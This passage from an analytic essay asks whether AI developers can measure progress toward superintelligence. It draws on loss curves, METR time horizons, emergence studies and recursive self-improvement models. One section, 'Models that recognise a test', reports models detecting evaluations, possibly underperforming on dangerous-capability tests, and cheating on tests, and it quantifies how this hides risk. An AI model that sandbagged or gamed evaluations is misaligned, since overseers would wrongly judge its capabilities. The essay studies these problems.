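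gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong, explains the acceleration in much this way. It is common knowledge, according to gw, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, came a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Once OpenAI had solved its problems with pretraining, it had more chips available than its earlier models had needed, and could train several larger models in quick succession. By gw's estimate, Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were only five or six months apart. Outsiders usually put the length of a very large training run at three or four months, so these runs may have overlapped.

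gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it. One detail in Mowshowitz's account supports it. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, although GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5.5 more than a year later. OpenAI could evidently have had a lower loss earlier by paying for larger models, and for a while it chose not to.

If gw is right, the fast rate of 2026 should not last, because OpenAI can use up two years of delayed research only once. But a backlog is still dangerous in the way premise 4 describes. It lets a developer combine better methods and a larger run in a single step, with no intermediate models to test. Overlapping runs make this worse, since the developer has to choose the next model's size before it finishes testing the last one. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take only slightly longer than one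 large training run.

AI assistance is another possible cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR study of progress at Anthropic, which found that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. If AI was helping OpenAI's researchers as much, that could have caused some of the fall in loss. In that case, the fast rate might continue or even increase.

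*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, objects to METR's reading of the Anthropic data. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and nobody thought AI assistance was responsible, because coding agents were not yet good enough. The rise in Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both changes, with Anthropic adopting it later.

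That is a good reason to doubt that AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, but reinforcement learning can't explain OpenAI's loss curve, because it comes after pretraining. The main alternative to AI assistance as an explanation for the loss curve is the delayed research that gw describes. Both could also have contributed, if AI helped OpenAI's staff finish old projects.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of code, and a small sample may happen to suit some models better than others.

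The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model makes a total error of 900 on a passage of 1,000 tokens, a loss of 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well will have a loss of about 0.95. The change could have hidden some progress and made the years before 2026 look flatter than they were. It would not have caused the steep fall afterwards, because GPT-4o came out in 2024.

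Ord also points out that OpenAI measured loss on code. Developers now train their models on more code, so a newer model might predict code much better without improving as much at anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested this concern on 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He used web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text were closely correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to the results.

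Ivanov's finding makes it less likely that the use of code explains the whole acceleration, but it doesn't rule out an effect on OpenAI's models, which Ivanov could not test. OpenAI could settle most of this question by publishing each model's training compute and its losses on several kinds of text.

### Why loss and ability can move separately

The Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index that METR maintains show no break from trend in the abilities of OpenAI's models in 2026, when the company's effective compute may have grown about fiftyfold a year. If it did grow that fast, a large increase in the resource seems to have improved the scores by only about as much as usual, which is some evidence against a narrow gap between weaker and stronger models.

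In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed as an explanation that models may differ in how efficiently they use many output tokens, as well as in how well they predict the next one. A model that gets better at long chains of reasoning will do better on benchmarks even if its base model has hardly improved. OpenAI's models relied on the two kinds of progress to different degrees at different times, and both indices let models use as many output tokens as they need. The total could therefore rise steadily while loss stayed flat and then fell sharply. This explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

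Earlier data fit this explanation quite well. Epoch AI compared eight types of curve by how well each predicted results that it had not yet seen. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models made an immediate jump and then improved two to three times as fast, at a time when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model just five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools, so a model has less opportunity to benefit from more output. (Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, which makes any change hard to detect.)

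Ivanov tried to separate the two kinds of progress with a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. Among the 19 open-weight models, scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, with a plausible range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year in total. So about half of the progress came from something other than better pretraining, which matters for anyone who wants to use loss to set limits on AI.

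This complicates the search for S. If abilities keep improving at a fixed loss, then the loss at which a model would become superintelligent is rising, and the pretraining compute needed to reach it is falling. A laboratory could keep the same base model and still lose part of its margin each year. Ivanov warns that the results may not apply to the leading closed models, but OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggests that the same thing can happen in those models.

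### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Developers ultimately care about what a system can do, and they can't tell from a loss of 0.69 whether it can run a laboratory. Davidson's 2023 report looked at the resource gap in terms of capabilities, comparing AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks with AI that can readily do all of them. He calls the ratio of their effective compute the "effective FLOP gap" (FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic used in training).

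"Readily" means that organisations would profit from having AI do the task and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. The definition therefore measures what AI could do, even if most employers are slow to adopt it. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, a ratio of 10,000, and his range is from about 10 to about 100 million.

The range is so wide because it depends on how much AI can carry over from short tasks to long ones, and Davidson had little evidence on this in 2023. Suppose that AI learns each task by trying it many times, and that each attempt at a 1,000-hour project takes 1,000 times as much compute as an attempt at a one-hour job. If AI needs the same number of attempts at both, learning the project takes 1,000 times as much compute. But if most of the project consists of short jobs that the AI has already learned, it may need far fewer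 attempts, and the gap could almost disappear.

A scaling law can convert his ratio into loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a model at 0.76 can do 20% of cognitive tasks and *a* is 0.05.

| Effective FLOP gap | Loss of AI that does all tasks, E = 0 | Loss of AI that does all tasks, E = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (low end) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 (best guess) | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 100 million (high end) | 0.30 | 0.54 |

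On Davidson's best guess, the abilities that Pachocki expects at 0.68 to 0.70 would arrive well before AI could do everything. At the low end of the range, they would arrive at about the same time, so a laboratory that trained a model to make one more scientific breakthrough might find that the model could also replace its staff.

The time this would take depends heavily on which of METR's two rates continues. With the best guess and E = 0, loss has to fall by 0.28. That would take almost 13 years at the rate from before February 2026 and less than two years at the rate since. The shorter time would require OpenAI to keep multiplying its effective compute extremely fast, which would be difficult if much of the recent growth came from a backlog.

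Nobody has established what share of cognitive tasks current AI systems could readily do. The evidence is mixed, since AI has proved famous theorems but fell short of the standard for an employee in Hong's tests. Suppose the share is 60%, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points. Half of Davidson's gap would then remain. Closing it would take a hundredfold increase in effective compute on his best guess, but only about a threefold increase at the low end of his range. A developer could make a threefold increase in a single training run.

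## Whether developers can tell how capable a model is

At the low end of Davidson's range, a single training run could take a laboratory from today's systems to AI that does all cognitive work. The laboratory could still avoid an accident if it knew before the run what the new model could do. Under premise 3, nobody can locate S in advance, so the laboratory may not have a reliable forecast. But a developer who takes small steps could avoid an accident without a forecast, provided that tests of each finished model are accurate.

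### Forecasting abilities before a run

Developers can forecast a model's pretraining loss fairly well, but they can't yet tell from the loss what the model will be able to do. Yudkowsky made this point in a remark that thezvi quotes. OpenAI could have forecast that a model would reach a loss of 0.76, but not that a model with that loss would do groundbreaking mathematics. Its researchers could learn that only once they had the model. Each new model shows which abilities come with its loss, but developers won't know the loss at which superintelligence appears until a model reaches it.

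A few years ago researchers argued about a related problem, which they called emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, defined these as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

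Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger language models came from the scoring. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they found in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit on the same arithmetic problems, the models improved smoothly as they got larger.

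The effect is easy to reproduce with a question that has a ten-digit answer and a series of models, each more likely than the last to get any given digit right, with independent errors.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance that the whole answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
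| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

On a test of 100 such questions, the first model would probably get none right, and the next only about three. Anyone who looked only at complete answers would think the models were barely improving until the ability suddenly appeared, even though the middle column rises steadily throughout.

This explains most of the mystery of emergence, but some of the danger remains because many real tasks are all-or-nothing too. An attack on a computer network, for example, either gets in or doesn't. A twenty-step plan succeeds 12% of the time when each step has a 90% chance of success, and 82% of the time when each step has a 99% chance. A developer could predict that rise by tracking the individual steps, but only after thinking of the plan and working out its steps.

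Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every sudden improvement. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same pretraining loss. On some tasks, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave credit for assigning the right answer a higher probability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reviewed earlier results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable trend only 39% of the time.

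Charlie Snell and colleagues had more success in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear with less pretraining, and used the results to predict how much pretraining a model would need without the extra training. In some cases they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

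A developer who is watching for a particular ability, and who never increases effective compute by more than a factor of four (0.6 orders of magnitude) in one step, might get some warning of it. The method helps much less with a tenfold increase, and it doesn't help at all with an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Why tests run out

Once a model exists, its developer can give it tasks and count how many it completes. METR calculates its time horizon from such counts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

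chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein gives examples of the tasks. Choosing which of several files probably holds a password takes a person a few seconds, and GPT-2, a 2019 model, could do it. Writing a short program to process a table of data takes minutes. One of the hardest tasks, repairing a neural network after somebody has scrambled part of it, takes a machine learning engineer about eight hours.

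A benchmark becomes a poor measure of a model's capability once the model can do nearly every task in it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark can't separate a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from an extremely good one if both score 100%. In practice the upper limit is often a little below 100%, because some questions contain mistakes.

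If *b* is set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 20-hour horizon should complete 83% of four-hour tasks, and a model with a 100-hour horizon should complete 96%. On ten such tasks, the difference is about one success, so a single faulty task could hide a fivefold difference in horizon. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

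The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but people have to complete them too. Having three people complete one month-long task would require METR to pay for three months of expert work to get one point on the chart. Early in 2026, a member of METR's staff predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the evaluation team might struggle to create software tasks that would still be hard enough by the end of the year. By then agents had already produced web browsers and compilers (programs that translate code for a computer to run), which would have taken people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested.

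Time horizons, the most familiar measure of AI progress, also have a limit that more money can't remove. They compare a model with the people who can do a task, so they don't work for tasks that nobody can do. For example, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before 2026, so there was no human completion time for it. Superintelligence is far beyond the best humans, so the measure stops working before a system gets there.

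### METR's update of November 2026

METR extended its collection of tasks in the capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would probably take people far longer to complete, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement, including some that resemble parts of AI research.

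Progress on tasks with checkable answers continued at least as fast as before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate continues, the leading models will be doing ten-week tasks a year later, and METR will need a test with tasks longer than that.

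The models did worse at judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers to use, and staff scored the designs. None was good enough to use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Those results fit the pattern of uneven abilities, but they are much less precise than the results for software. Most of the figures for how long the new, longer tasks take people are estimates, and there are only a few judgement tasks. If a model is below the bar one year and at it the next, those two points are not enough to establish a reliable trend. METR would therefore find it hardest to forecast when models will gain the abilities whose absence may be holding current systems back.

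Even the software results depend on how long the tasks are assumed to take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results after allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's testers were all faster or slower than usual by about as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon might really be 17 or 92 hours.

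An error of a factor of 2.3 is tolerable for a developer predicting when models will reach a given capability, because at one doubling every 3.6 months it amounts to a little over four months of progress. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

Equal steps on the chart aren't equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A model that crossed an easy stretch like this would seem to have improved greatly, and there may be other easy stretches among the longer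 tasks that METR has only just begun to use.

### Benchmarks and real work

Companies can also measure models on the work their own staff give them, as OpenAI did for AI research in November (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

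On the illustrative curve above, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's staff were evidently asking for something harder than METR's tests, which come with full instructions and a clear definition of success.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap between benchmark scores and real performance. It compares the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, based on their benchmark scores, with the length found in internal data from OpenAI and Google. The expected length was 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. In Faisal's account of the same figures, the real lengths were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmarks implied roughly nine and six hours.

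Part of the discrepancy may come from the method. Naam didn't have METR results for these models, so estimated those results from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Employees may also give agents tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. But other evidence also suggests a discrepancy. A research update in METR's *Notes* found that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests.

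For avoiding accidents, overestimating a model is safer than underestimating it, because a developer who stops too early loses money, while one who underestimates the model could pass a danger threshold. Benchmarks don't overestimate ability at every task. The agents built better browsers and compilers than their horizons suggested, because the instructions were exact and the agents could check their own work. Hacking is similar, so a developer who divided every benchmark result by 33 might accurately estimate a model's ability as an office assistant but badly underestimate its ability as a hacker.

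Giving outside evaluators better access to a company doesn't settle these questions. Anthropic let outside evaluators see confidential evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it showed as a whole.

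### A finished model has no fixed ability

How capable a model appears in tests depends on what people do with it after pretraining, and they can keep finding better methods. So far, though, these measurements have been based on the assumption that a model has a definite level of ability that a good enough test would reveal.

The usual example of models with similar pretraining losses but different capabilities is GPT-4o and o3. Lorica reports a 22-point difference between their capability scores. The September 2026 version of Epoch AI's own table lists 129 for the original GPT-4o and 147 for o3, a difference of 18 points. Models without the reasoning methods were gaining 6 points a year, so even the smaller difference equals about three years of progress at that rate.

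In the same table, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 153, although their losses are similar. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses but score 138 and 159. An inspector who knew only the loss could not have told the models in either pair apart.

These models differ in more than their post-training, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3, which it had released less than a month earlier. V3 scored 133 and R1 scored 140. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day in July 2025, one of which reasons at length before it answers. That version scored 145 and the other 139. In both cases, post-training and longer reasoning added about as much as a year of the older kind of progress.

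Such gains have to be expressed as compute before they can be compared with the resource gap. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues defined the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same benefit without the improvement. Suppose a web browser raises a model's score from 50 to 60. If the model would need five times the training compute to reach 60 without the browser, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

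"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys five ways to improve a model after its initial training: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating training data. Most of the improvements raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Where an improvement required further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

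A 20-fold gain is 1.3 orders of magnitude. In the earlier example, the developer with a wide gap left a margin of one order of magnitude below S, so one such gain would more than use it up. If the model's weights are public, outsiders can also do any extra training.

The next such discovery may help less, for three reasons. The survey measured gains on the benchmarks where each method helped, which exaggerates the effect on general ability. Two methods may also fix the same weakness, so two fivefold gains need not combine into a 25-fold gain. And developers now use most of these methods before they test a model. METR also tries different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before each evaluation. The margin only has to cover the improvements that testers missed, but nobody can measure those until they are found.

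### More attempts and more computation

Running a model many times also raises what it can achieve, as long as someone can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, then

chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). A DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of a set of software problems when given one attempt at each, and produced at least one correct answer for 56% of them when given 250 attempts at each.

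Real attempts at a task aren't independent. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours, and METR tested it on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition would help with the tasks that had mixed results. For the tasks it always failed, six runs aren't enough to show whether repetition would help. If the true chance of success were 2%, the model would still fail all six runs 89% of the time. Someone who can make a hundred attempts and needs only one to work could therefore succeed at a task the model always failed in testing.

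Using more computation on a single attempt can also help. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that do this, and Epoch scores them slightly higher than the standard versions, by 0.3 points for GPT-5 and 3 points for GPT-5.5. Neither difference is large compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so extra computation at this level seems to matter less than the original change to reasoning models.

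There is a dispute over how much recent AI progress came from developers spending more to run models for longer. If most of it did, progress should slow when that spending becomes too high. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded from the costs of METR's tasks that most recent progress probably did not depend on unsustainable spending. A reader of its blog suggested a simple check: comparing how quickly inference costs and time horizons double.

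For example, suppose the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles every four months. If the cost of each attempt doubles at the same rate, the AI's cost per hour of equivalent human work stays the same, and an employer who could afford it can still afford it. If the cost doubles every two months instead, the AI becomes eight times as expensive per hour of human work within a year, and people would soon be cheaper.

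If Redwood Research is right, a developer can't rely on running costs to keep a powerful model out of ordinary use. People would also have less time to prepare for a new ability than if it were enormously expensive to use at first and became cheap later.

Even if progress is affordable on average, a test result still depends on the test's budget. A government or a rich criminal might spend a thousand times as much on one important task as an evaluator spends on each of a thousand ordinary ones. An evaluator who claims that a model cannot do something should therefore state the amount of computation, the tools and the number of attempts, just as anyone giving a figure for S should specify the algorithms and data.

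### Models that recognise a test

All the errors described so far could occur with a model that always performs as well as it can. But a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. It may also perform below its ability, either because its training has made low scores advantageous in some situations or because it has not learned to use its full ability on that kind of task.

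Evidence is growing that models can recognize tests. In work included in METR's notes for November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a honeypot (a deliberate temptation to misbehave).

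A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it, just as students usually try harder when they know they are being tested. But a model that can tell which tests concern dangerous abilities could underperform on those alone, and this would not show in its general scores.

This kind of error is worse than ordinary noise. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when an evaluator runs more tests. If a model holds back on every test of a certain kind, a thousand more of them will produce the same wrong answer with greater confidence. In the earlier formula, a consistent underestimate of *d* orders of magnitude reduces the real margin from *m* to *m* − *d*, so

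chance of overshoot = Φ(−(*m* − *d*)/σ).

With a margin of one order of magnitude and an uncertainty of half an order, the chance is 2.3% when *d* is zero. If underperformance makes the model look half an order of magnitude weaker than it is, the chance rises to 16%, but the developer will still believe it is 2.3%.

Developers can also overestimate a model that cheats, since it may get a high score by exploiting a fault in the test. METR searches for cheating with software and then has several people review the suspicious runs. This is one reason an evaluation that should take about a day usually takes at least one or two weeks.

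### How much warning smooth trends give

The best reply to premise 3 is that a developer doesn't need to know S if progress is gradual and somebody is always measuring it. Individual tests are poor, but combining many of them has shown a steady trend. Epoch's index kept rising by about 14 points a year even during the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain measured.

The steps from one record to the next have been small as well. In Epoch's table, the largest increase in the top score since the start of 2025 was 3.2 points, when GPT-5.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. That is less than three months of progress at the usual rate. Individual companies have made bigger jumps, such as Anthropic's from 150 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 155 with Opus 4.6, which is about four months of progress.

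Scaling up training has also failed to produce the large jump that some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that much more reinforcement learning and some much larger training runs might bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. Developers did scale up both, and progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but there were no very large jumps.

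This record is good evidence that developers can roughly predict how capable a new model will be. A developer who trained a slightly larger model with familiar methods could reasonably expect a slightly higher score. The record covers only public models, though, and a company might skip several steps internally before releasing anything. Progress also varies more between kinds of task than a single index suggests. Epoch AI found most of the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

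A smooth index may show that the next model will probably score 165, but it has a more basic limitation: nobody knows what score corresponds to S, or to the lower threshold at which a system could cause a catastrophe. Scores become useful as a warning only with other evidence that a threshold is close, such as a model that can complete most parts of a dangerous task but not yet all of it.

Companies have sometimes acted on such signs without waiting for proof. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* recounts that OpenAI released GPT-5 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic and Google DeepMind took similar precautions with their models. This is a sensible response to uncertain measurements, and it doesn't require an exact threshold. It is harder to apply to superintelligence,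 because safeguards on a product do little if the model becomes dangerous while it is still in the laboratory.

The value of a warning also depends on how soon the danger follows. Greenblatt put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. It is now about 110 days. If a test showed that models were within a factor of ten of some dangerous horizon, people would have about 23 months to prepare at the historical rate but only about 12 at the current rate, and a safety team that needed 18 months would not finish in time.

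## Whether AI doing AI research would shrink the gap

Those warning times assume that progress follows its current trend. If AI systems speed up AI research, developers will have less time than the trend suggests, and they may also have much less to do. Suppose that S requires 10,000 times the effective compute of a laboratory's present system. If humans do the research, the laboratory has to find every improvement and buy every extra chip. But if a system with ten times the effective compute of the present one could do AI research by itself, people would only have to supply the first factor of ten deliberately, and the AI could supply the remaining factor of 1,000 by improving its own software.

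### The intelligence explosion and the nuclear pile

The British mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

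Good's machine is above S from the start, so his argument can't explain how a developer might reach S by accident. Later versions of the argument start with a system below S, because a system only has to be good at AI research to improve AI, and could still be very bad at other things, such as diplomacy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also disputes that the intelligence explosion is certain. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them, progress will slow down.

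Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between those two outcomes with a nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built the first one in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite into a pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is 0.9994, a single split leads to a total of about 1,700 splits (1/(1 − *k*)), and the reaction dies out. A pile with a *k* of 1.0006 would look almost identical, but its reaction would keep growing until something stopped it.

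In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky gives 1.0006 as the value for the pile's first successful run, with the reaction doubling every two minutes. His figures are roughly right. For every 100 splits, he counts 242 neutrons emerging within about 0.0001 seconds and 1.58 emerging about ten seconds later. The average delay is 0.065 seconds, which he rounds up to 0.1. Doubling takes about 1,160 rounds of splitting, which would take about two minutes at 0.1 seconds per round and about 75 seconds at 0.065.

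He also calculates that if the fast neutrons alone had given the pile a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Neutrons in a graphite pile take closer to 0.001 seconds to cause the next split, so a doubling time of about one second is more realistic, but nobody could have controlled that by hand either. For that to happen, the pile's total *k* would only have had to rise from 1.0006 to about 1.007.

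Fermi avoided this because he measured the pile as it grew and could work out in advance which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. AI developers have no measurement that reliable, although researchers have proposed several equivalents of *k*.

### How the returns to research set the pace

The simplest equivalent is the returns to software research, *r*: the number of doublings in software efficiency that each doubling of cumulative research produces. Cumulative research means all the relevant work that anyone has done so far. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Three steps then give the time that each doubling takes:

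1. One doubling of efficiency requires 1/*r* doublings of cumulative research, so the total must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. The next doubling has to multiply a larger total by the same factor, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last one.
3. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who get through the work twice as fast.

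Therefore

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is 0.7, for example, each doubling requires 2.7 times as much research as the last, but the workforce has only doubled, so it takes 1.35 times as long. The table starts from an assumed first doubling time of six months. Thirteen doublings multiply efficiency by about 8,000, which is close to Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap.

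| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | First 13 doublings | All further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 months | 67 years | No finite total |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 months | 6.5 years | No finite total |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.8 months | 3.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.5 months | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If the first doubling takes *T* and each one takes *q* times as long as the one before, the sum is *T*/(1 − *q*). With *r* at 2 and a first doubling of 6 months, that is 6 ÷ 0.293, or about 20 months. Software can't double in efficiency infinitely many times, so *r* must fall eventually. But a system needs only a limited number of doublings to reach S, and *r* might not fall until after that.

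If *r* is below 1, the feedback gradually weakens, and people have to keep adding chips to maintain the pace. The developer then still has to supply most of what its system needs to reach S. If *r* is well above 1, the important threshold is the level at which AI can take over the research, which could be far below S.

### How strong the feedback may be

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimated the effects in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They used a range for *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If *r* is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58% chance that it is above 1. They estimated about a 60% chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of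 progress into less than one.

They were describing a time when AI can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback is while AI only helps. It sustains itself if

*r* × *e* × 6.5 > 1,

where *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5 is the number of points that a model gains when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. One extra point therefore has to increase research effort by about 15%.

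The actual increase seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff more recently reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the gain, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point. But they expect the benefit per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

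A different estimate of algorithmic progress would reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who estimated tenfold progress a year when he included every stage of making a model. If research effort still triples each year, *r* is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1, and the requirement falls to 7% a point, below 9%. But research effort has probably been growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

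So the 9% estimate is below the threshold on one reasonable set of figures and above it on another. In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe their calibration as very loose. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but they find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

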